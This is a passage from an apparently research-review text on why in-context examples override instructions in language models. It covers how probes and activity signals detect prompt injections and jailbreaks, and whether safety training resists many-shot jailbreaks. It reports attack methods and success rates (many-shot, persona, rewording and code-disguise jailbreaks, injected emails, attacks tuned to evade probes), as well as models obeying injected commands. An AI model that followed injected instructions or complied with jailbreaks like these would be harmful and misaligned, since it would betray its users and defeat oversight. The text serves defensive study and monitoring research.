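| Opposites in English | "sweet" (+56) | "sweet" (+49) |
| Opposites in French | Starts of two French words for "sweet" (+31 and +27) | "sweet" (+54) |
| Opposites as multiple choice | An opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

The function vector carried the format along with the task, while the concept vector produced the right answer whichever source it came from. But across all tasks, function vectors had the larger effect when the formats matched, and concept vectors did very little on bare questions. Models therefore seem to have a task representation shared across formats, but it isn't the main driver of their answers. Opiełka and colleagues did not include written instructions, so it is unknown whether "give the opposite" produces the same concept vector as a list of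 opposites.

### Copying words and performing tasks

Function vectors also help explain how French replies can affect the answer to a new question, which exact copying by induction heads cannot explain. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with the heads that make up function vectors in 12 models with up to 7 billion weights.

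In seven of the models, the top 2 percent of heads by induction score and the top 2 percent by function-vector score had no heads in common. In the other models, the two groups shared 5 to 15 percent of their heads. The two abilities were still related, since function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than about 90 percent of all heads.

Because of this relationship, switching off induction heads can also remove some function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt therefore switched off induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads. In models with over a billion weights, this harmed learning from ten examples no more than switching off random heads did. Switching off function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads seriously harmed this learning. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

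Olsson and colleagues linked in-context learning to induction heads, but they used a different measure, which was how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, Yin and Steinhardt also found that induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in most of the larger models. During training, many heads began as induction heads and later became function-vector heads, and none changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that simple copying helps models learn the more abstract skill.

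This suggests that examples can override instructions through two mechanisms. Identical replies such as "EU" can do so through induction heads, while varied French translations probably require something more like a function vector. The interference view is compatible with both, since a task vector could persist just as a copied word does. But nobody has checked which heads are responsible when a model breaks an instruction in Camassa and Shiller's experiment.

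The label "function-vector head" also covers heads with different effects. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) reports a head that pushes against the right answer on tasks with an abstract rule but supports it when the task is to give a word's opposite. The head's negative effect came almost entirely from the answers in the examples.

Instructions and examples may also depend on the same components later in the model. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, studied abstract rules in three model families and identified three stages: abstracting the pattern, working out what comes next, and retrieving the word to output. Individual attention heads' contributions grew as much as eightfold between one example and ten. Injecting function vectors without any examples raised accuracy to as much as 86 percent. The vectors largely replaced the second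 stage, but worked only if the third was intact. If an instruction vector also needed the third stage, instructions and examples could remain separate through most of the model and compete only near the output. Wessel's results don't show whether it does, because the vectors came from examples.

### When the task takes effect

The timing matters too, because the museum's instruction comes long before the answer it should control. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tracked two signs of a task at different points in prompts with examples. They used Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion weights. For the first sign, they trained a simple decoder to identify which of 14 tasks the prompt showed. For the second, they copied the activity at a token into a bare prompt and checked whether the model then did the task.

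The decoder could identify the task from tokens throughout the examples, but the copied activity made the model do the task reliably only when it came from certain tokens, mainly the colon just before an answer. Vectors from longer lists of examples worked better, so the activity at that one token summarised many examples. Two counting tasks were exceptions. The models got much better at them with more examples, but a vector from 32 examples recovered less than half of that accuracy.

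Li and colleagues therefore distinguish a lasting sensitivity to the task, which has no effect on the output, from an active representation that forms only when it is needed. On this account, a decoder might find Russian in the museum chatbot's activity throughout the conversation, but the representation that determines its next reply would form only when that reply begins. By then, the context also contains the French replies, which can affect the representation.

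Instructions do leave a usable trace earlier, before the model reads the question. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's activity at the final punctuation mark of an instruction. Some pairs of tasks used the same question with different instructions, such as to give an animal's usual colour or to say whether it can fly. The researchers then replaced the instruction with a meaningless filler token and copied the recorded activity into it. The model ranked the right answer higher, so the activity at the punctuation mark held much of the information the model needed to identify the task.

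Copying the recorded activity from two layers together often helped more than the sum of the effects of copying each one separately. Testing one layer at a time could therefore miss the effect of an instruction.

Pretrained OLMo 2 models also formed these traces, but Bigoulaeva and colleagues found that the traces selected the right processing in later layers only after further training. A model can therefore represent an instruction without the representation controlling its behavior, as goal neglect requires. However, Davidson and colleagues found that in three pretrained models, including OLMo 2, an instruction vector from the further-trained version substantially raised accuracy. The later processing must therefore already exist to some extent in the pretrained models, but they may lack a link from the trace at the end of the instruction to the activity that drives the answer.

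### Task vectors as beliefs

Some theoretical work supports the idea of a single belief. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained small models from scratch on artificial sequences, such as rolls of biased dice. Each die had its own bias, and the model had to work out from the rolls which one it was seeing. They found that the activity in the middle layers was approximately a sum of three parts:

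activity = overall average + (w₁·v₁ + w₂·v₂ + …) + effect of the current token

Here v₁ is the vector for the first die and w₁ is its weight. The weights are never negative and add up to one. They closely matched the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives for each die after the rolls so far. If the rolls made the first of two dice 80 percent likely, the activity would be about 0.8·v₁ + 0.2·v₂ plus the other two parts.

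For dice outside the training set, models used directions nearly perpendicular to these vectors, but only models trained on enough different dice could do this. The formula failed for sequences with hidden bracket patterns, where no short summary captures the information the model must retain. Yan, Yang and Zhong also applied their method to a full-sized language model, using the persona experiments by Bigelow and colleagues, and found that the weights again changed with accumulating evidence much as a Bayesian belief would.

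*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) fits this picture. It reports that the function vector for a whole prompt is close to the sum of one smaller vector for each example, and that attention gives more weight to examples that help identify the task. But adding vectors is not the same as adding log odds, because later layers can respond nonlinearly to the sum. Interference could also build up one reply at a time, so this result does not favour either view.

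A single vector may be too simple to represent some tasks. In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) propose that an injected task vector works like one example that combines all the original examples. They proved, for a simplified model, that one such example cannot represent certain one-to-one mappings, and task vectors also failed on these mappings in real language models. Injecting several vectors worked better on a range of tasks. So if a vector for "answer in Russian" seemed to vanish after fifty French replies, the model might still represent the instruction in a form that a single vector cannot capture.

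### Information that a model encodes but does not use

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tested whether models can act on structure they have picked up from a prompt. They arranged unrelated words on a hidden grid and showed models a long sequence in which each word was followed by one of its neighbours on the grid. The models' internal activity came to reflect the grid, representing neighbouring words more similarly.

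The models could continue the walk when it was at the start of their own reply. They did much worse when the walk was in the user's message and they had to continue it in a new reply, even though their activity reflected the grid about equally well in both cases. This suggests that continuing a pattern immediately is easier than carrying it over to a later turn. It does not explain why French replies persist across turns, though those models are continuing a familiar language rather than a newly learned map.

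In a second test, models saw examples of a rule, such as moving two steps across the grid, and had to apply it to a new word. Even on the smallest grid, they were right only about 40 percent of the time. Some exceeded 75 percent when the words' coordinates were written out, so the rule's difficulty explains at most part of the errors. The strongest reasoning models that Lepori and colleagues tested also had only partial success.

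Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) found in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* that models perform better after seeing solved cases, each with a walk, a rule and answers. Each case put the words in different places, so the models could not copy the answers. Performance improved in nine models from seven families, and some tests used up to 32 cases.

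In the Qwen3 models examined most closely, probes could read the grid equally well with or without solved cases in the prompt. But with solved cases, the grid information moved to a nearly perpendicular set of directions, and a probe trained on prompts with solved cases failed on prompts without them. Compared with removing random directions, removing the grid information also did more harm when there were solved cases, which suggests that the model was relying on it more. Examples can therefore change whether a model uses information it already had.

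### The experiment that is missing

Nearly all of these studies use instructions and examples that agree, or only one of the two. No published study appears to extract both kinds of vector when the instruction and the examples conflict.

The closest study, by Jiao and colleagues, tested prompts with a single bad example among good ones. Using probes, they found both the correct rule and the wrong one in the early and middle layers. To see when the model settled on an answer, they converted the activity in each layer into word probabilities, as a model normally does only after its last layer. Neither rule had a noticeable probability until the late layers. In the last layer, the correct rule had a probability of 39 percent and the wrong one 22 percent, compared with 53 and 0 percent when every example was correct. The two rules thus coexisted until near the end, but both came from examples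 rather than an instruction.

A researcher could use the museum case to run the missing experiment. They would make a Russian vector from instructions alone and a French vector from examples alone. They would then give the model the Russian instruction followed by French replies, varying the number of replies from 0 to 50, and measure the strength of both vectors just before the next answer. Finally, they would remove each vector in turn and measure the change in the log odds of a French answer.

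| Explanation | Russian vector as French replies accumulate | French vector if users object to the French replies | Removing the Russian vector after the crossover point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Weakens, if the cues share one representation | Weakens sharply | French becomes more likely |
| Interference | Stays about as strong | Changes little | French becomes more likely |
| Goal neglect | Stays about as strong | No clear prediction | Little effect |

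If the outcome depends on how the model represents the speaker, the French vector should be strong when the model represents the replies as its own and weak when it represents the same text as part of a web page.

The vectors would have to come from prompts with the same layout and length as the test conversations. Opiełka and colleagues found that a change in format can change the vector, and Matsutani and colleagues found that examples can move the information elsewhere. Without matched prompts, a weaker reading for Russian might only reflect one of these effects. The researcher should also check that removing the Russian vector makes the model ignore the instruction when there are no French replies. If it doesn't, other heads may still be carrying the instruction, and a small effect from removing the vector after fifty French replies would not be evidence of goal neglect.

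## Can a model's internal state show in advance that the context will win?

If the museum chatbot's internal activity showed that it was about to answer in French, software could stop the reply or repeat the instruction before a visitor saw anything. Researchers have found many internal signals linked to jailbreaks and prompt injections, but the evidence supports stronger claims about some than about others.

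A signal accompanies override if it is usually higher in conversations with fifty French replies than in conversations with none. It predicts override if, before the model starts its answer, it distinguishes conversations with fifty French replies that the model will answer in French from those it will answer in Russian. It helps cause override if changing the signal changes the language of the answer.

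To be useful, a prediction from the model's internal state must also be more accurate than simpler predictions. Bigelow and colleagues' formula already predicts the average rate of override from the number of examples, so a probe that has only learned to count French replies adds no information.

### Changes in activity after reading outside text

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, looked for the trace that an injected command leaves in a model. Their method has four steps:

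1. Give the model the user's task alone and record its activity at the last token.
2. Give it the same task followed by the outside text, such as a web page, and record the activity again.
3. Subtract the first recording from the second.
4. Use a simple classifier to decide whether the difference looks like the effect of ordinary text or of text containing another task.

In most of the tests, both prompts ended by asking the model to list the requests it was about to carry out. The researchers took the recordings before the model wrote anything. They trained the classifier on harmless injected tasks, such as trivia questions, and tested it on programming tasks, dangerous requests and jailbreaks.

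The classifier's performance was measured by AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen prompt with an injection higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With the best layer, it reached at least 0.99 on each of six models with 3.8 to 70 billion weights. In one of the models, it also distinguished a question addressed to the model from the same question asked rhetorically in the text.

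These results show that the signal accompanies injections, but not that it predicts whether the model will follow them. The change in activity was about as large when the model ignored the injected task as when it carried it out. Abdelnabi and colleagues see this as an advantage for security, because it lets them detect an attack without working out whether it will succeed.

The signal depends partly on how the model interprets the text. In one test, Mixtral 8x7B had to summarise conversations full of instructions meant for someone else. The change was measured as a distance, using a second version of the method. This distance averaged 0.55 for clean text and 1.57 for injections. For the conversations, the distance was 1.15 when the prompt only described the text as a conversation, and 0.54 when it also emphatically told the model to ignore any instructions inside.

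A later contest tested the method against people who were trying to beat it. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes how 839 participants wrote emails meant to make an assistant send an unauthorised message. They knew which defences they faced and received feedback on each attempt. The organisers later ran several detectors on all the emails that had triggered the assistant's email tool, using thresholds that produced no false alarms on a set of harmless emails.

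| Detector | Caught, first phase | Caught, second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier, newer version | 67.8% | 48.7% |
| Activity differences in Phi-3 14B | 76.1% | 89.6% |
| Activity differences in Phi-4 14B | 88.1% | 99.8% |
| Activity differences in Phi-3.5 MoE | 94.9% | 99.1% |
| Language model asked to judge the email | 99.4% | 96.5% |

The method worked well, though not at the near-perfect level of 2024. The higher first-phase figures for newer models are somewhat inflated, because the organisers added newer models to this defence only in the second phase. Teams that got past the activity-based detector needed 159 attempts on average, compared with 89 for the text classifier and 506 for the language-model judge.

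Avoiding detection also seemed to make attacks weaker. Across all the defences in the first phase, about 19 percent of detected emails triggered the tool, but only 4 percent of undetected ones did. However, the participants could not see the models' activity. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) reports that an attack tuned directly against a probe in Qwen3-4B cut the probe's detection rate from 100 to 48 percent while the model kept obeying the injected commands.

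### Attacks that work and attacks that fail

A detector can score well overall because it spots attacks that the model would have resisted anyway. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) checked for this by scoring five internal signals separately on successful and failed injections. They used 2,000 attacks on each of two models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, and compared each group with the same 1,000 harmless prompts. The table gives AUROC.

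| What the signal measures | Qwen: successful | Qwen: failed | Gemma: successful | Gemma: failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention moving away from the user's task | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Whether the model has just read an injection | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| How much outside text resembles system text | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Whether the prompt contains an injection | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
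| Concepts the model could put into words | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

For Gemma, the probe trained to detect injections in the prompt had by far the best overall score, 0.94, but attention was better at identifying attacks that worked. Gupta and Tembey's explanation is that a model has to use the injected text to obey it, so a signal that tracks what the model attends to is more closely tied to the outcome than one that detects suspicious text.

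The attention signal comes from the end of the prompt, so it is evidence for prediction, but the evidence is indirect because Gupta and Tembey compared successful attacks with harmless prompts rather than with failed attacks. The successful attacks may also have been worded differently, so part of the gap could reflect the type of attack. Ye and colleagues' role probes provide a closer test, because the injected command stayed the same and succeeded more often when the probe's reading was higher.

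Gupta and Tembey also cite Dong et al. (2026), who found that Qwen3-8B can recognise an injection without resisting it. In 634 steps of agents' tasks, the model had read an injection and a probe had registered it. In 47 percent of these steps, the model acknowledged the risk in writing but did nothing to defend against it. Probes trained to detect exposure to an injection scored 0.96 to 0.98, while probes trained to predict whether the attack would succeed scored 0.83 to 0.89. An attack's success therefore seems to be predictable, but less so than its presence.

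### Shortcuts and false alarms

Some probes' high scores have little to do with the model. In the usual test, a probe has to distinguish moments when an agent has just read an injection from other moments in the same conversations. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) showed that seven numbers describing the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts were enough to score between 0.91 and 0.98, without access to the model's activity.

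Kale and Vishwanath then tested probes in six models on harder comparisons, including the same moment of the same task without the injection and a harmless notice formatted like an attack. At the default threshold, standard probes raised false alarms on a median of 80 percent of the clean moments and 98 percent of the harmless notices. When they added such cases to the training data and used a slightly different classifier, the rates fell to 17 and 11 percent. With a stricter threshold, the new probes still caught 95 percent of the attacks that had fooled the agent. In applications absent from the training data, the probes caught 82 percent.

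A probe for the museum chatbot could rely on the same kind of shortcut. If every conversation that ends in French is long and every one that ends in Russian is short, the probe may learn to detect only length. To rule this out, the researcher would need equally long conversations with Russian replies, and enough conversations that have the same number of French replies but end in different languages.

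Even an excellent monitor raises mostly false alarms if override is rare. Suppose it catches 99 percent of overrides and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of normal conversations, and that one conversation in 1,000 is affected. Out of 100,000 conversations:

| | Conversations | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Override | 100 | 99 |
| Normal | 99,900 | 999 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,098 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms are right, or about 9 percent. Catching the one missed override would hardly change this, but cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1 percent would make about half the alarms right. AUROC does not depend on how common override is, so a score of 0.99 does not show what share of alarms will be right.

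An alarm that is right 9 percent of the time would be a poor reason to block a customer, but it may be good enough to trigger a slower check by another language model, which would then have to read only 1.1 percent of conversations. If the second check had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first, about 91 percent of the conversations flagged by both would be real overrides. In practice, the same harmless text may well trigger both. According to Kale and Vishwanath, companies already use probes as a first filter, and Anthropic runs them on tool outputs across many of its products.

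### Movement away from refusal

Many-shot jailbreaks have their own internal signal. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They recorded the models' activity on separate harmful and harmless requests and found the two directions along which the recordings varied most. They then placed 1 to 16 harmful examples before a harmful request and tracked where the models' activity on that request fell along these two directions.

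After one example, the models' internal activity on the request was in the same region as for other harmful requests, which the models normally refuse. It moved towards the harmless region as the number of examples rose to 2, 4 and 8, and by 16 it formed a separate cluster on the harmless side. The steady movement in both models is good evidence that the signal accompanies the attack. But the map doesn't show whether the requests whose activity has moved furthest after, say, eight examples are the ones the model will answer.

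Chen and colleagues explain the movement by comparing examples in a prompt with training data. If a developer trained the model on the harmful examples, each would change the weights slightly, and these changes would shift the activity for the final request. They argue that reading the examples has approximately the same effect:

shift in activity ≈ (η/N) × the sum, over N examples, of the shift that a training step of size 1 on each would cause

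Here η is the size of the training step that reading the examples imitates. The formula gives a reason for the direction of the movement, but it does not by itself explain why more examples move the activity further. It divides the sum by N, so sixteen similar examples would have the same effect as one unless η also grew.

The comparison led Chen and colleagues to a defence that adds one fixed safe example, a harmful question with a refusal, between the user's request and the model's reply. The table shows how often many-shot jailbreaks succeeded on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

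| Model | Without the safe example | With the safe example |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 4.2% |

The paper is inconsistent about how many harmful examples produced these figures. It labels them all as results with 32 examples, but elsewhere it reports the same Llama rate for 64 and the same Qwen rate for 256. The defence still worked at every number of examples tested, up to 256.

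The attack's success depended heavily on the position of the safe example. For Llama, the attack succeeded 58 percent of the time with the safe example at the start of the prompt, 42.5 percent with it in the middle and 4.2 percent with it at the end. The formula does not predict this difference, because it adds up the effects of the examples regardless of their order. The difference would be expected if the model gave less weight to older evidence, or if the most recent reply interfered with the attack. Simple copying of the refusal is a less likely explanation, because the models refused hardly any more harmless requests than before. On one test of such requests, Llama's refusal rate rose only from 9.0 to 9.2 percent.

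Chen and colleagues describe the safe example as pulling the request's activity back towards the region linked to refusal, but they measured only its effect on replies. These models compute the activity at each token from that token and earlier ones, so an example placed after the request can't change the activity at the request itself and has to act on later tokens. The defence shows that a small change to the context can reverse the outcome, but not that the movement on the map caused the jailbreak.

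### Recognising harm and refusing

The map also combines recognising that a request is harmful with refusing it, which a model can represent separately. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured a direction for each. For the harm direction, they took the average difference between 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests at the last token of the request. For the refusal direction, they did the same with the tokens between the end of the request and the start of the reply. In the later layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions were nearly at right angles, so one could be active without the other.

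They then looked at successful jailbreaks of three kinds, none of them many-shot:

| Kind of jailbreak | Harm direction before the reply | Refusal direction before the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to play a persona | Active | Suppressed |
| Rewording the request | Suppressed | Active |
| Disguising the request as code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

A monitor that read only one of these directions would therefore miss some attacks. The reworded requests are especially hard for such a monitor, because the models complied even though the refusal direction was active. Arditi and colleagues had earlier found that removing this direction stops models from refusing harmful requests and adding it makes them refuse harmless ones, so it has some control over behaviour, but a high reading evidently does not guarantee a refusal.

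Over the first 32 tokens of the reply, however, both directions became strongly active for the persona and rewording attacks, and moderately active for the code attack. The model's internal state seemed to reflect what it was writing, but the reply continued. A monitor that waits for the first few words may therefore catch jailbreaks that look harmless beforehand, though it can only interrupt a reply that has already started.

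Chua and colleagues also trained the models to activate the two directions together, which cut the average success rate of four attacks by more than three quarters. The training included ordinary practice at refusing, so that figure alone does not show how much linking the directions contributed.

Measuring both the refusal direction and the harm-recognition direction during a many-shot jailbreak would help separate the explanations of override. If harmful examples suppress refusal but leave recognition of harm intact, the model is in a state similar to goal neglect. If recognition fades too, the examples have changed how the model interprets the request.

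### Drift from the assistant persona

Another group of signals describes the character a model is playing. *Persona Vectors* (2025) represents a trait as a direction in a model's activity. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used a similar method in *The Assistant Axis* to measure how far a model has moved from its usual assistant persona. They asked Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activity in each role. The assistant axis is the average activity of the normal assistant minus the average across the roles.

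In conversations of up to 15 turns with a simulated user, the models stayed close to the assistant persona when helping with code or writing, but drifted away from it when discussing emotional problems or the nature of AI, although nobody was trying to jailbreak them. The user's latest message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in a model's position on the axis, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous position. This is evidence against the persona simply persisting from turn to turn, though the user's messages were themselves responses to the earlier conversation.

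Lu and colleagues tested prediction more directly. They gave a model a role and an unrelated question, recorded its position on the axis as it answered, and then made a harmful request, using 2,750 opening turns and 440 harmful requests in total. Models further from the assistant persona gave more harmful replies on the next turn, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52, so position on the axis accounts for roughly 15 to 27 percent of the variation in harmful replies. One reason the correlation is not higher is that distance does not show which persona the model has adopted. A model playing an angel and a model playing a demon are about equally far from the assistant persona, but the one playing the demon is more likely to help with a harmful request.

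They also changed the signal while the model was running. Whenever activity along the axis fell below a threshold, they raised it to that threshold and changed nothing else. In Qwen and Llama, this cut harmful replies to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60 percent without lowering overall performance on four capability tests. The assistant axis is thus one of the few signals with evidence that it both predicts and affects the model's behavior. However, these experiments set the persona with instructions and conversation, not with a run of examples.

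### Which signals generalise

A model's internal state can help predict whether a jailbreak will work, but prediction tends to fail when the kind of attack changes. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 methods, including prompts with several examples. They trained probes on the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt to predict whether each attempt would work. With equal numbers of successes and failures, the probes were right more than 80 percent of the time in three models and at least 70 percent in two others.

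When Kirch and colleagues left one attack method out of the training data and tested the probes on it, average accuracy was usually below 70 percent and often worse than guessing. The probes may have partly learned to recognise the attack method, since some methods worked far more often than others. The probes also detected something that affects the outcome, because using them to alter the models' activity could nearly double the success rate of harmful requests or reduce it. A signal that helps cause one kind of jailbreak can therefore be useless for predicting another.

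Switching models may cause similar trouble, even if the new model was trained on the same data. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) trained 150 small models from 75 pretraining runs, three on each of 25 datasets. They gave them all the same safety training, varying only the order of its examples, and measured how often each model failed to refuse each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts.

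| What two models shared | Correlation between their failures |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same data, but different runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the run nor the data | 0.779 |

The attack that worked best on one model also worked best on another from the same training run 67 percent of the time, but only 27 percent when the models came from separate runs on the same data. These models had only a billion weights, and the results describe their replies, not their internal signals. Still, if a prompt breaks one model but not another trained on the same data, a monitor cannot rely on features of the prompt alone, and a developer who pretrains a model again should retest the monitor.

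Activity differences have the widest record of transfer among these signals. They carried over from harmless injected tasks to malicious ones and then to thousands of emails by human attackers, but they mainly detect that an injection is present. The attention signal was the best guide to successful injections in both models that Gupta and Tembey tested. The assistant axis covers both deliberate persona jailbreaks and unintended drift. The safe example used against many-shot jailbreaks also stopped attacks that escalate gradually over several turns, but Chen and colleagues mapped the movement of activity only for many-shot prompts.

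None of these studies showed that a signal trained on one major kind of override, such as prompt injection, could predict another, such as an agent's goal drift or a chatbot's shift into French. Such transfer may be difficult because instructions and examples act through partly separate attention heads. A probe trained to detect injected commands in a model's internal state may miss an override caused by fifty ordinary replies.

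## Does safety training stop models learning from harmful examples, or only delay it?

A monitor can catch a many-shot jailbreak, but it doesn't make the model less susceptible. Developers would rather train the model so that harmful examples have little effect. Bigelow and colleagues' formula treats examples as accumulating evidence. In this formula, training could lower b, the log odds of harmful behaviour with no examples in the prompt, so that a jailbreak needs more examples. Or it could lower γ, which sets how much the examples add to the log odds. The table uses the same invented values as before, with an exponent of 0.5.

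| Effect of training | b | γ | Crossover point | Probability of override after 256 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −6 | 1.5 | 16 examples | Almost 100% |
| Lower starting point | −9 | 1.5 | 36 examples | Almost 100% |
| Half the slope | −6 | 0.75 | 64 examples | 99.8% |
| No slope | −6 | 0 | Never | 0.2% |

Here, halving the slope delays the crossover more than lowering the starting point does, but does not prevent it. A delay is enough if the crossover lies beyond the end of the context window, which was easier to achieve when windows were short. A million-token window has room for several thousand short exchanges. To withstand 3,600 of them with γ at 1.5, a model would need a starting point b below −90, or odds of about 1 in 10^39.

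### Anthropic's attempts in 2024

Anil and colleagues modelled the probability of a harmful reply after n examples as −log P(harmful reply) = C·n^(−α) + K, and checked whether safety training raises C or lowers α. Raising C makes harmful replies less likely for any number of examples, while lowering α makes adding examples less effective. If K is zero, the number of examples needed to reach a given probability is proportional to C^(1/α), so when α is 0.5, doubling C means an attacker needs four times as many examples.

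Anil and colleagues first tracked the curve during ordinary supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. C (the curve's height) rose, but α (its steepness) did not fall. They then trained models to resist the attack, using harmless replies to many-shot jailbreaks with up to ten examples, and tested them on jailbreaks with up to 30. Again C rose and α hardly changed. Reinforcement learning on similar prompts gave the same result, even when these prompts were half of the training mix. In Anthropic's summary of the work, they wrote that fine-tuning "merely delayed the jailbreak". An attacker can also undo part of the delay by adding a different kind of jailbreak, which lowers C.

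After enough fine-tuning, adding harmless examples to the prompt no longer made a harmless reply more likely, presumably because the model already gave such replies without them. The training had made harmless replies the default but had not made the model less responsive to harmful examples.

Raising the third number, K, which is the level that the curve approaches, would also protect the model. If K were 5, the probability of the measured reply could never exceed e^(−5), or 0.7 percent. But training did not noticeably change K either. Anil and colleagues concluded that an effective solution would have to lower α or raise K.

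Changing the prompt worked better in one case. With 205 harmful examples, the attack succeeded 61 percent of the time on requests involving deception. Putting examples of refusals before the prompt lowered this only to 54 percent, but warnings placed before and after the prompt lowered it to 2 percent. The refusals may have done little because they came first. The single safe example that Chen and colleagues tested also worked poorly at the start of a prompt, but it worked well at the end. Anil and colleagues did not measure whether the warnings would make the model's answers to ordinary requests worse.

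### Suppressing a behaviour and bringing it back

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, tried to find out what training changes by deriving a curve from Bayes' rule. Suppose a model considers two possibilities, an unwanted behaviour and everything else. Their formula can be written in two lines:

probability of the next example = w·p₁ + (1 − w)·p₀

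w/(1 − w) = (ρ₁/ρ₀)·(p₁/p₀)^(k·n)

Here w is the model's belief in the unwanted behaviour after n examples of it. The behaviour's starting probability is ρ₁, and ρ₀ is the starting probability of everything else. The probability of such an example is p₁ under the unwanted behaviour and p₀ otherwise. Finally, k is how efficiently the model learns from examples.

Training that changes only ρ₁ lowers the starting point but doesn't change the slope. In a hypothetical case where ρ₁ is 1 in 100, k is 1 and each example is twice as likely under the unwanted behaviour as under the wanted one, the model comes to favour the unwanted behaviour at the seventh example. Cutting ρ₁ to 1 in 10,000 only postpones this to the fourteenth. To flatten the slope, training would have to bring p₁ closer to p₀ or lower k.

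Arora and colleagues tested this on small models trained from scratch on artificial text from five random processes. They fine-tuned the models on only one process, which suppressed the other four, and then put examples of the suppressed processes in the prompt. After light fine-tuning, the examples brought the suppressed processes back. In the fitted numbers, the starting probabilities changed a lot, but what the models had learned about each process changed little. Heavier fine-tuning also damaged what they had learned, but larger models needed more fine-tuning before the suppressed processes stopped returning.

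They also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs. DPO changed more than the starting probabilities, and even made the models worse at predicting the process it was supposed to favour. All the formulas they tested, including the power law, fitted worse as this training went on.

Arora and colleagues compared the pretrained and assistant versions of Llama 3.1 8B on harmful requests and three unpleasant personas. Unsafe behaviour was initially less probable in the assistant version, but with enough examples the fitted belief in it came close to certainty in both. They took this as evidence that the assistant training had lowered the initial probability of the behaviour without changing the model's ability to learn it from examples.

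That conclusion depends on the Bayesian formula, because Arora and colleagues estimated the starting probability by fitting the formula to the curve and did not measure it directly. Several other formulas fitted the real models about as well, and they do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian. Their results agree with those of Anil and colleagues, who used a different formula and different models. But both papers describe models from 2024 or earlier, and Meta's assistant training for Llama may not have included any many-shot jailbreaks.

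### Training that flattened the curve

In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025), Ackerman and Panickssery got a different result when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 prompts. These included ordinary conversations, number puzzles that the model had to solve from examples, and many-shot jailbreaks that ended in a refusal or a polite reply.

They combined this with input cleaning, in which the company running the model removes any real role labels from the user's text. A pasted conversation then has to use invented labels, which the model may not recognise as marking its own replies. Half of the jailbreaks in the training data had invented labels.

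The table shows the share of replies that two other language models judged appropriate, averaged over the two judges. The prompts contained as many examples as would reliably fit, which was 28 for the third set of harmful requests and 48 for the rest.

| Test | No defence | Cleaning only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 3.5% | 36.5% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Harmful requests, set 1 | 55% | 99% | 98% | 97.5% |
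| Harmful requests, set 2 | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful requests, set 3 | 78.5% | 100% | 96% | 99.5% |

The training changed the slope as well as the starting point. In three of the four tests, more examples no longer made the bad reply more likely. In the fourth, set 1, the slope was about half as steep as with cleaning alone, so training still looks like a long delay there. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that jailbreaks would begin to work on that set at around 256 examples, which would need about four times as much text as the model's context window can hold.

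Ackerman and Panickssery think their training succeeded where the earlier attempt failed because it included invented labels. The length of the test prompts relative to the training prompts may be just as important. Anil and colleagues trained on at most ten examples and tested with up to 30, so their models faced prompts much longer than any in training. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 harmful exchanges or 65 insults and tested with no more than 48, so the flat slope might not continue for attacks longer than those in training. A fair test would train a model on 50 examples and attack it with several hundred.

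Cleaning alone may also have worked so well partly because the model was small and less capable. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that Llama often failed to parse the invented labels. If so, a more capable model might resist less. They also tried to help the model distinguish the user's text from its own by adding directions to its internal activity, an idea close to the fourth view of override. The additions were either too weak to stop the jailbreaks or strong enough to disrupt ordinary learning from examples. Fine-tuning with these additions did not reliably work better than fine-tuning alone.

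### Mixing harmless and harmful examples

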